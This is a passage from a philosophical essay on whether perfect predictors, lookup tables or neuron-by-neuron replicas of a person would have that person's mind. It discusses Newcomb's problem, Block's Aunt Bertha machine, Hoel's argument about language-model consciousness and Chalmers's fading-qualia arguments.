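He also distinguishes errors that affect all players alike from errors that depend on what a player thinks. Suppose the simulation is excellent but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. No player has a reason to expect such a mistake, because it is equally likely for everyone. If instead the simulation goes wrong whenever a player thinks of a particular argument, a player who has just thought of it can hope to beat the game. The predictor must therefore be about equally good with every sort of person, including the ones who count letters, and not just good on average. Crude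 methods are likely to fail at this.

Lewis had already written in 1979 that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation", but he meant simulation loosely. The predictor makes a replica of the person, puts it in a replica of the person's predicament, and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, and it could be quite a bad one. Lewis thought the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner facing the same offer. By that standard almost anybody can simulate almost anybody, but we wouldn't call two prisoners copies of one man just because both are wondering whether to confess. Even if every predictor had to simulate the person, we would still need to know how closely the simulation had to match.

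### How far statistics can go

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) worked out what a predictor could achieve without simulation. The predictor sorts people into groups and finds out how each group tends to choose.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Out of 1,000 people, the large group has 40 one-boxers and the small one has 110. If the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone in the large group and "one" for everyone in the small group, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). If it also forecasts "one" for a random 14% or so of the large group, it correctly predicts about 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. That is far above 0.5005, and the only thing the predictor knows about each person is which group they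 belong to.

The percentages would be hard to collect. People's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they do with real money, so Neal's predictor has to trick a large sample of people into believing they face a predictor with a proven record. Neal says this would require ample funds and flexible ethical principles.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close to trying this in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice, and 65% of them took one box. The program didn't exist, but the researchers found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this overstates how well the rule would do with new people, since the researchers chose it using the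 same 40 sets of answers.

People can also often work out what a crude method has predicted. Neal discusses a story by three other writers in which an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out that the first box is empty before she chooses.

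More facts about each person allow better forecasts, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to learn how each group behaves. It can assume that the facts interact only in pairs, which leaves 231 numbers to estimate, but that assumption is at best roughly true. If the facts include the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, nobody in the records is enough like Anna to base a forecast on. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and surroundings. Some people's choices might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

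I find this convincing as an argument against statistics but less so as an argument for simulation, because someone who knows a lot about how a thing works can use that knowledge to skip steps.

### Predicting a program without running it

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, performs about a million additions when n = 1,000,000. Someone who has read the program can instead multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result, which gives 500,000,500,000. This shortcut predicts the program's output perfectly for every n, yet almost nothing in it corresponds to what the program does. Similarly, if a program deliberates about Newcomb's problem for an hour, but its last line tells it to take one box whatever the deliberation produced, someone who reads that line can predict the choice without following the deliberation.

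Not every program has such a shortcut. No general method can determine for every program whether it stops, and computer scientists have proved that some tasks take a long time by any method. Even if a predictor must do as much work as the original on those tasks, it need not follow the same steps. Two sorting programs, for example, can produce the same sorted list in different ways.

Nobody knows how much of a person is like the adding program. Quite a lot of Anna probably is, since Ben can predict her reaction to cold soup with little thought, but I would be surprised if all of her were. I suspect that a predictor able to answer every question about her would use shortcuts wherever they existed and otherwise work through something close to her own reasoning. This is a guess about brains, and it doesn't follow from the idea of prediction.

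Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives a reason to think that at least part of a person cannot be predicted by a short cut. (Constructor theory is a programme in physics that states laws in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible.) On this account, a person with free will can create new knowledge while choosing. Nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it, and the only way to create it ahead of time is to simulate the person. The simulated person will then be creative in the same sense.

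The first half of this seems right. If Anna's choice will depend on an idea that no one has ever had, a predictor that knows the idea must have come up with it before her. But it might have done so in a different way. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and neither was simulating the other. The predictor must also know that *Anna* will have the idea this afternoon, and simulating her does seem the obvious way to find that out.

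Some decision theorists think that any two equally good ways of predicting you are equally instances of you, and equally conscious, even if one simulates your brain particle by particle and the other reasons abstractly about what you would do. They admit that this is counterintuitive but accept it mainly because it is simpler. A theory of choice already needs an account of which things in the world depend on what you decide, and they would rather reuse that account than add a separate theory of which of those things have minds.

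Critics argue that a predictor might get you exactly right from high-level facts, without enough detail to amount to a person. Simplicity is a reason for choosing among theories that fit the case, but the two sides disagree about whether the simpler one fits. I side with the critics. It may well be sensible for Anna to treat a proof about her much as she would treat a simulation, since both give a result that matches her choice. But multiplying two numbers and halving the result doesn't perform a million additions, even if it predicts their total exactly, and I don't see why thoughts should be different.

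### Flipping a coin

Suppose that Anna tries to escape by choosing at random, taking one box with probability p. Aaronson points out that the predictor can respond by putting the million in the box with the same probability p. Assuming that the two random events are independent, her expected payoff is

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The first term covers the cases in which she takes one box and the million is there. In the second, she takes both and the million is there, and in the third, she takes both and it isn't. If she takes one box and it is empty, she gets nothing. With a fair coin she can expect $500,500. The sum is largest when p = 1, so the original argument for taking one box still applies, and two-boxers can still say that her coin has no effect on what is in the box. The puzzle therefore remains, and the predictor needs only the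 right probabilities. Aaronson told a commenter that the same is true of quantum randomness in the brain.

Neal notes that the predictor can be right as little as half the time under this rule. Nozick had stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which Neal finds as odd as leaving it empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Neal also points out that some choices that seem random are predictable. For example, you might decide to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. The result may surprise you, but anyone who has your phone number could predict it.

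Real randomness is another reason a perfect copy of a person might not predict her perfectly. If Anna decides by measuring a particle whose result quantum mechanics leaves open, no predictor can be sure what she will do. A second Anna, identical in every respect and measuring a particle of her own, would choose differently about half the time if the odds were even. This is presumably why Aaronson requires a predictor to give only the odds.

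Someone still has to find out the odds. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, links free will to events with several possible outcomes where "we can't even talk coherently about a probability distribution over them". A student asked whether simulating the person many times and counting the results would give the probabilities. Aaronson said that the interesting case is the one where, as in real life, we can't run repeated trials. If we can't get p, we can't calculate the sum above.

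### The contrarian

Now suppose Anna sees the predictor's forecast before choosing and is determined to prove it wrong. She takes both boxes if the forecast is "one box" and one box if it is "both", so either forecast will be false.

*Completeness of simulations*, an online discussion, works through this problem. It begins with an exact simulation of a man, which someone uses to print out what he will do in every possible circumstance. In one of these circumstances he reads the forecast for that very circumstance, and it isn't obvious that any correct entry exists. A commenter put the difficulty in terms of functions. Let h(x, y) be what the man does in situation x when he hears the forecast y. An honest forecast g(x) must satisfy

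g(x) = h(x, g(x)).

If the person always answers with a number one higher than the forecast he hears, then h(x, y) = y + 1, and every forecast he hears will be wrong.

But another commenter noticed that the predictor can still be right about everything. It can correctly predict that Anna will take both boxes if she hears "one" and one box if she hears "both". It can't truthfully tell her what she is about to do, so it has to lie or keep quiet. In Newcomb's problem it keeps quiet, because the opaque box hides its prediction. Neal mentions a version with transparent boxes, where a player can defeat any predictor by taking one box if she sees that it is empty and both if she sees the million.

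Some contrarians can hear a correct forecast and still fulfil it. Suppose a predictor tells Anna how full she will pour her glass, from 0 to 1, and on hearing y she pours 1 − y. If the predictor says "half", she pours half. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such forecast if her response lies in the same range and varies continuously with what she hears. One of the commenters thought this would cover people generally, since the laws of physics are continuous, as long as the forecast came in a continuous form such as a video. With two boxes and a spoken forecast, Anna has no halfway option.

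If Anna obtains the predictor's program, she can run it on herself, read the answer and do the opposite. But to produce that answer, the program must simulate Anna running the program, which involves simulating Anna running the program, and so on without end. Alan Turing used a similar trick to prove that the halting problem has no general solution. He supposed that some machine could solve it, then used that machine to build another that does the opposite of what the first predicts. A reader of Aaronson's blog post *Summer recapitulates life* proposed a similar strategy of taking both boxes only if the predictor's main loop eventually halts.

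In practice, Anna has only a laptop and one afternoon. If the laptop is still running at six o'clock, she must decide some other way. A predictor with a much faster computer can simulate the whole afternoon, including the laptop. The contrarian therefore doesn't show that perfect prediction is impossible, because a predictor can predict her choice if it has more computing power than she does and doesn't let her see its forecast.

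### Could anyone copy a brain?

If classical physics were true, a predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in Anna's body as precisely as it liked, without disturbing her, and calculate what would happen next. Chaos would make this very hard, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they grew tenfold every second, measuring a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only six seconds. But classical physics sets no limit on precision, so the predictor could in principle always measure better.

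Quantum physics does set a limit on copying. According to the no-cloning theorem, no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed. This is because quantum processes are linear, which means that applying one to a combination of two states gives the same result as applying it to each state and combining the results. Suppose a machine turns state A into two copies, AA, and state B into BB. Given A + B, it must then produce AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), or AA + AB + BA + BB, which is a different state.

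Neal concludes that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. But thinking may depend only on coarser features of the brain, which someone could measure well enough without doing harm. He calls this an empirical question that nobody can yet answer. He thinks one could probably create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some participants it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. He describes this opinion as somewhat but not highly informed. The decision might depend on a fine detail of a memory or the exact timing of a reaction. If he is right, a predictor could contain a mind very like Anna's and still occasionally predict her choice incorrectly.

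Aaronson takes the other possibility more seriously. In 2005 he mentioned the no-cloning theorem only in passing, as something a sceptic might use against the predictor. By 2013 he had made it central to a speculative account of free will. On this account, the universe may contain quantum states, left over from its beginning, to which nobody can assign even probabilities. If chaotic processes in the brain amplify these states enough to affect what we do, no measurement could give a predictor the information it needs to work out Anna's choices, or even their probabilities. Some readers objected that he overstated how precisely one would have to measure a person to predict them. I would bet that the readers are right, because Anna's friends can already predict much of what she does, though that is far from predicting all of it.

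These obstacles don't apply to a computer program. Neal points out that engineers design digital computers so that their states are easy to copy, despite the quantum physics of the hardware. If an artificial intelligence faced Newcomb's problem in an artificial environment, with no input from outside, the predictor could copy it, run the copy on a faster machine, and predict its choice perfectly before the original finished deliberating.

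## Could a machine give all of a person's answers without thinking?

The clerk who reported odd or even from a printed list didn't need to count. If a long enough list could hold all of Anna's answers, a machine could predict her perfectly without going through any of her thoughts. Block described a list of this kind in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and argued that a machine could use it to hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence.

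### Aunt Bertha

Block starts from Turing's test of typed conversation and gives the judge a fixed time, say an hour, to tell a machine from a person. English has finitely many words, and a person can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In some of them, the party who types every second sentence makes sense throughout. Block calls these "sensible strings". He interprets sense loosely, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge begins by asking for some. A large, clever and very well-funded team could in principle write down every sensible string.

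The machine uses the list like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the judge might open with, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. Conversations that begin the same way share that part of the tree, which saves a lot of space.

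The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives sample branches of a table-lookup program in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If the judge opens with "Looks like rain", the machine replies that its garden can use the rain. If the judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. It never has to work out what the weather is like. McDermott noticed that the replies also need timings. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would reveal that it was a machine. Each reply must therefore specify when to type each character.

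Block expects the programmers to find that they must imagine a definite person and history to write convincing replies. They might choose his Aunt Bertha, and write what she would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype and asked her silly questions. He admits this doesn't quite show that a machine could duplicate a real person's responses. But he adds that the programmers could work out exactly what she would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

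That addition makes the machine a test of Aaronson's definition, because its answers are now those of a particular person rather than just sensible ones. It gives Aunt Bertha's answers to anything anyone could type to her in an hour, including things nobody ever will type, so it predicts her perfectly for an hour of typed conversation.

Block thinks the same method would work for the rest of her behaviour. Suppose that someone's eyes sent the brain pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. There would be finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could list a response to each sequence. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version in which a surgeon removes your brain and a set of spreadsheets controls your body by radio. Each sheet has three columns, which list the possible states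 of your sense organs, what your muscles should do in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. With the right entries, your body behaves just as it would have with your brain controlling it.

### "The intelligence of a toaster"

Block concludes that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He says all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of it as a reply to that very conversation and put it on the list. But if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't really the parents'.

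Block compares the list machine to a two-way radio. If you talk to a clever friend over one, sensible replies come out of the speaker, but nobody thinks the radio composed them. Your friend has to hear each question before answering it, whereas the programmers finish their work before the judge asks anything. So the machine, unlike a radio, can respond sensibly with nobody at the other end. Block's argument requires the machine to have this capacity, because he is arguing against the behaviourist view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly.

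Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows a performance to mislead us. He is answering critics who might object that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. In his example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who watched only one board would think Jones was a genius, and would change their mind on learning how he did it.

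Block also considers the objection that his view is chauvinistic. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but process information quite differently from us, and he agrees that it would be crude to call them unintelligent for that reason. But he doesn't require thinkers to work in any particular way. He only excludes the machine's way, which he considers too simple. He can't say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks, but he argues that he doesn't have to. We could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition.

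Block says in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because searching a list is such elementary processing. The radio and the chess player suggest a different reason, that its words come from someone else, but Block holds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, without programmers. The programmers only explain why it seems clever. On this view, we can judge the machine by what goes on inside it during the conversation, whatever its history.

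According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion. Pelczar rejects it. He holds that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do has the same mental properties as your brain, so the spreadsheets believe whatever you believe. If he is right, Aaronson's 2005 definition is at least a good test for having a person's kind of mind. But his view also requires accepting that a search function and three columns of entries are enough for a belief.

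Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He thinks the example supports a form of behaviourism, and that as far as psychology is concerned, what goes on inside may be chaotic.

The machine's talk is odd in that it has no information about events after the programmers finished, and it has no replies left once the hour is over. Block replies to the first point that a Robinson Crusoe can be intelligent without knowing the news. The second limit applies to people too, since no human could pass a five-hundred-year test, and programmers could in principle prepare a list for a test of any length that a human could manage. If every word is what Aunt Bertha would have typed, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the machine's side of the conversation. Ben-Yami's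 diagnosis may fit a machine that merely talks sense, but it is much less convincing for one that matches a real person.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Suppose the judge types 1,000 words in the hour, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, which gives up to 10^4000 branches. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each of those atoms contained another universe of the same size, and each atom in that universe another, we would need fifty levels, counting our own universe as the first, to have one atom for each branch.

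Most of those branches are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. Block considers an estimate that counts only meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 of them to the hour, and arrives at 10^1500 conversations. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried a smaller vocabulary. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, calculates that twenty remarks of ten words each, in the 850 words of Basic English, would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. A tree that stores only one reply to each remark has to branch only on the judge's ten remarks, but that still leaves about 9 × 10^292 paths. McDermott, who allows longer messages, finds about 10^367 possibilities for each one. Over fifty exchanges that comes to about 10^18,350. (He gives the total as 10^17,500, which hardly improves matters.)

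Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and such an account must hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case creatures the size of electrons could record the entries for us.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers someone who thinks that no computer could pass Turing's test. This sceptic can't say that passing is impossible in principle, because the table shows that some program would pass for a conversation of fixed length. He could still object that the table needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. In the estimate above, each extra word multiplies the size of the tree by 10,000. But to turn this into an argument against computers in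 general, he would have to show that *every* program that passes is exponentially inefficient in time, memory or program length. The size of the table doesn't prove this much stronger claim.

Aaronson's definition of "you" covers the table, though he could amend it to exclude absurdly large predictors. Block discusses a similar amendment, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on how the machine produces its answers. Likewise, if Aaronson excludes the table for being inefficient, predicting Anna is no longer enough to be Anna.

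Size does matter, however, if we treat good answers as evidence of thinking and not as its definition. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that, with enough memory, a lookup table can reduce computing to a minimum. Nobody has that much memory, so if a machine on a desk can answer any question as Anna would for an hour, it isn't using a complete table and must be working a good deal out. It might still use shortcuts that are nothing like her thoughts, so this rules out only the most extreme way of answering without thinking.

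### Lookup tables and language models

Block's argument is about thought, but the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used lookup tables to argue about consciousness, meaning whether a system has any experiences. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) begins with how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They compare what the theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from its behaviour. For example, a theory might predict from a brain scan that a woman is seeing red, and scientists would check this against what she reports seeing.

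If we replace the system with a different one that gives exactly the same outputs, scientists get the same reports and draw the same inferences from them. Hoel argues that every theory is then either false or trivial. If a theory's prediction changes with the inner workings, it no longer matches the reports, and the theory is false. A theory whose prediction never changes depends only on behaviour, and it is trivial because its prediction can't conflict with the reports that scientists would use to test it.

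Hoel applies this to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In principle we could replace a language model with a very wide neural network that has a single layer between input and output, then replace that network with a lookup table. A table has no inner life to detect, so Hoel thinks only a trivial theory could imply that it is conscious. Any theory that implies the language model is conscious must therefore be trivial or false, and he concludes that language models aren't conscious.

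In a June 2026 reply titled *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta calculated that a table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model of about 40 gigabytes, would take up 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Nobody can build such a table, so it produces no reports to compare with the theory's prediction. julianrdcosta argues that anything that really does talk like a language model must have some non-trivial structure inside. That seems right, but having structure is not the same as being conscious, so the argument supports much less than its title claims.

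Hoel replied below the post that a substitute doesn't have to be buildable. He wrote that if we could clearly describe a machine that would refute general relativity, we wouldn't ignore it just because it was too big to build. He added that the table is only the last in a chain of substitutes, and that he could use others instead. He is right that the table doesn't have to be buildable, because we defined it by its answers and so already know what they would be.

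A better objection comes from Block's chess player, Jones. Suppose a theory implies that Aunt Bertha is conscious and her table isn't. Hoel counts this as a failure, because both produce the words "I'm awake". But once we know that the words came from a list, we have a good reason to stop treating them as evidence, just as we stop admiring Jones's chess. The theory may well be right about both cases. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, another blogger, jacktlab, objects that Hoel assumes that two major approaches to consciousness are false: illusionism, which treats it as a kind of illusion, and interactionist dualism, on which a non-physical mind affects the body.

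Hoel also has to explain why the argument doesn't show that people aren't conscious. In his blog post *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, he says that people learn all the time and that a fixed table doesn't learn as they do. This doesn't seem to help, because the table can show all the outward effects of an hour's learning although nothing in it learns. If the judge teaches Aunt Bertha a card game in the first ten minutes, her table will play it as well as she does in the last ten, because each entry depends on everything the judge has typed so far. So a theory that ties consciousness to learning will also conflict with the table's reports.

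Hoel has since relied less on the proof. He concedes in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) that it would no longer apply to a model if engineers added a minimal form of continual learning. He now uses the lookup table as an example of a system with as little potential for consciousness as possible, and proposes that engineers make AI systems more like it.

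### Where the thinking took place

Yudkowsky agrees that a lookup table isn't conscious, but he argues that a table giving exactly a human's answers is wildly improbable, so something must explain the match. The obvious explanation is that somebody took a detailed description of a human brain and computed the brain's response to every possible input. In that case, he says, the table is like a mobile phone with a very long delay. It produces talk about consciousness because someone conscious is at the other end.

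McDermott makes a similar argument about a table that a team of actors has written. In his first case, an actor plays Aunt Bertha live, so the judge is talking to the actor. In the next, a huge crowd of actors each prepare a reply to one possible message, and the machine sends whichever reply fits. The judge is still talking to an actor, after a short delay. The actors then prepare two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no length of delay at which the machine stops being a channel for the actors, so he refuses to let such a table take the test.

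He then offers a way to make the table without actors. It starts from a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and goes through these steps:

1. The original program reads a message, works out her reaction from what she knows, updates what she knows, and waits for the next message.
2. A compiler, which is a program that rewrites other programs, replaces "read a message" with a separate branch for each possible message.
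3. In each branch the message is now fixed, so the compiler works out her reaction in advance and keeps only the words and their timings.
4. The compiler does the same for the next message in every branch, and repeats this until the hour runs out.

The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these messages, type this reply", which is Block's table. McDermott points out that ordinary compilers make changes like these all the time, and that none of them affects what the program can do. He can find no step at which the program would stop being intelligent. So if the original model had Aunt Bertha's beliefs and memories, he thinks the table has them too. (He leaves conscious experience aside.)

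But in the third step, the compiler has to run the model to find out how Aunt Bertha would react to a message. If the model thinks, it does so then, and the branch afterwards contains only the result. The program loses its thinking one branch at a time. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the finished program still thinks, just as it doesn't show that a man who went bald one hair at a time still has hair. McDermott's argument about the actors supports the same conclusion. If their table is a delayed channel for the actors, the compiled table is one for the model.

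Another of McDermott's arguments is harder to dismiss. He says that people picture a clerk looking things up, notice that the clerk understands nothing, and forget to consider the table as a whole. If the judge says that his name is Pradeep, then "Pradeep" appears in the right places on every later branch, so the machine's position in the tree functions as a memory. But it does so only in a limited sense, because nothing in the position stands for the name separately from everything else the judge has said. The table therefore fails Chalmers's test for the same reason as the clerk's notepad. Readers can accept McDermott's argument only if they think that behaviour is enough for memory and that separate working parts aren't required.

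If the programmers needed a simulation of Aunt Bertha to decide the entries, and if a simulation of her can be a copy of her, then they created the copies while making the table. There would have been a vast number of them, because the programmers would have had to simulate every possible conversation to the end. Yudkowsky remarks that a table for all of a person's senses would be far worse, because most of the simulated people would go mad in a world where nothing they did had the expected effect. When the judge later talks to the machine, it plays back one of the recorded conversations without simulating her again.

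The programmers might have chosen the entries in some other way. If they knew Aunt Bertha as well as Ben knows Anna, they could have written many of the replies themselves, and the thinking behind those replies would be theirs. If they had a theory that let them skip steps, perhaps nobody went through her thoughts at all. And if someone pulled the right table out of an enormous bin by luck, no thinking produced it. Yudkowsky accepts that such a table wouldn't be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs".

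All these tables could be identical. Each would predict Aunt Bertha perfectly, so we can't infer from perfect prediction whether there was ever a second Aunt Bertha. To find out, we would have to know how somebody arrived at the entries.

Newcomb's predictor can simulate Anna once, in the one situation she will face, and write down what the simulated Anna does, so it doesn't need the whole table. Aaronson thinks there is a second Anna while the simulation is choosing. If so, she exists before the real Anna enters the room. By the time the real Anna is looking at the boxes, the predictor may have only a written prediction that she will take just the first box.

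## If the inner organisation matches, is there a mind like the original's?

A lookup table can give all of Anna's answers, but nothing inside it corresponds to the workings of her brain. Suppose instead that engineers build a machine with one part for each of her neurons, and that the parts affect one another just as the neurons do. This machine has her brain's organisation as well as her answers. Functionalists expect it to have a mind like hers, and the best-known arguments for that conclusion are in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

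Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have exactly similar qualia, whatever they are made of. By "fine-grained" he means detailed enough to determine everything the system would do. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain would probably qualify. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, or the claim might imply that Anna's sleeping twin shares her experiences.

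He means this as a law of nature. We can imagine a silicon Anna who feels nothing, just as we can imagine a world in which relativity is false. The question is whether such an Anna could exist in our world.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose Anna is at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the crowd is roaring, and she has a headache. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that a silicon system with her organisation would feel nothing. Chalmers asks what would happen if we turned her into such a system gradually:

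1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job. It picks up electrical and chemical signals from the neighbouring cells, computes the neuron's response, and passes it on in the same form.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly.
3. They carry on until no neurons remain.

Her organisation stays the same throughout, so she keeps cheering and talking about the bright uniforms. But she began with vivid experiences and ends with none. Her experiences must either vanish all at once at some step or fade gradually.

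If Anna's experiences vanish all at once, replacing a single neuron makes the difference between a vivid basketball game and nothing at all. No known law of nature has a jump like that, and any point for the jump would be arbitrary. If her experiences fade, then at some stage she sees dull pink where she used to see red, hears a distant rumble, and has only a slight headache. Yet she still says, and believes, that the colours are dazzling and the noise is terrible. She is awake, rational and paying attention, but wrong about almost everything she is experiencing. In ordinary life, people whose experience dims, as when they fall asleep, also become less able to respond to things. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the supposition that led to them and concludes that the silicon Anna would feel what the original felt.

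He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It assumes that:

- chips could do the neurons' jobs
- experience could not vanish at a single step
- what Anna believes about her experience depends on her organisation
- a rational person could not be so badly wrong about her own experience

Searle denies that Anna would be wrong. He imagines a patient who goes blind as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out that she can't see, but she hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. On this account her beliefs are true and she has lost control of her body. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head constitutes the new belief that she can't see. Her remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle doesn't think the chips constitute it. Chalmers seems right, unless beliefs can change while everything the brain does stays the same.

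Block accepts that Anna would be wrong but doubts that she is in good working order. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block thinks her introspection is malfunctioning, which is itself a fault. Chalmers says nothing is faulty because her organisation hasn't changed, but this assumes that only a change in organisation could be a fault. Someone who doubts the fully silicon Anna when she says she sees red will also want to know why they should trust the half-silicon Anna more, since the same organisation produces her words.

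Mogensen looks for an alternative to experience vanishing suddenly or fading gradually. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, just as water is H2O and not any other clear, drinkable liquid. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, so Anna never has the pattern that goes with a dimmer experience. But the thing in her head, which is clearly a brain at first, clearly isn't one by the end, and in between there is no definite answer. So for a while there is also no definite answer to whether she is having her original, vivid experience, though she is definitely not having any other. She never mistakes dull colours for vivid ones, because she never sees dull colours, and no single step definitely ends her experience.

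This avoids both of Chalmers's options, but it requires us to accept that there may be no fact about whether somebody has a splitting headache. Many people will find that at least as strange as a person being wrong about her headache. It also gives us no reason to think that experience requires neurons, although people who already think so can keep their view.

### A switch between two circuits

Even if the first argument works, the silicon Anna might see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against this:

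1. Suppose that Anna sees red when she looks at an apple, and that her silicon counterpart sees blue.
2. Consider the systems in between, with 10% of the neurons replaced, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must change the experience enough for a person to notice.
3. The two systems on either side of that step differ in only one circuit, which consists of neurons in one and silicon in the other.
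4. Install the silicon circuit in the first system as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
5. Flip the switch back and forth. The colour of the apple should change each time.

The two circuits do the same job, so flipping the switch changes nothing that Anna says, does or judges. Her experience of the apple could switch between red and blue while she stared at it, and she would not notice. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than fading experience. The same argument works if the silicon system has no experience at all.

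It assumes that people notice large changes in their experience when they are paying attention. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), points out that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Psychologists have found that people can miss large changes in a scene, but usually because they were attending to something else, whereas Anna is staring at the apple.

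Memory causes more trouble for the argument. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Anna must compare what she sees with what she remembers. If the silicon circuit also supplies the colours in her memories, she will now remember a blue apple, which matches what she sees. Someone who already believes that two people's colours could differ without anybody finding out may accept that one person's colours could change without her noticing. But the molecules in our brains change constantly, so if qualia depend on such details, everyone's could be changing now without our noticing. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since changed his mind and regards the fading argument as the better of the two.

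Chalmers remarks that somebody could in principle carry out the experiment with the switch, but that there would be no point, because the subject would report that nothing had changed whichever side was right.

### A nation, a room and a book

Opponents of functionalism have described systems that seem to have the right organisation but no mind. In 1978, Block imagined giving everybody in China a two-way radio and instructions for playing the part of a brain that controls an artificial body. If organisation is enough for a mind, the nation as a whole could have a headache even when nobody in it did. Block thinks this is absurd, and that what a system is made of therefore matters, at least for experience.

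In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those he receives. His replies convince the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. When critics suggested that the rules should simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes laid out like the connections in that speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concludes that a brain produces a mind through its particular causal powers, which a medium such as water pipes may lack. The usual reply, as with McDermott's clerk, is that the man is only one part of the system, just as a single neuron is only one part of a Chinese speaker's brain and doesn't understand Chinese by itself.

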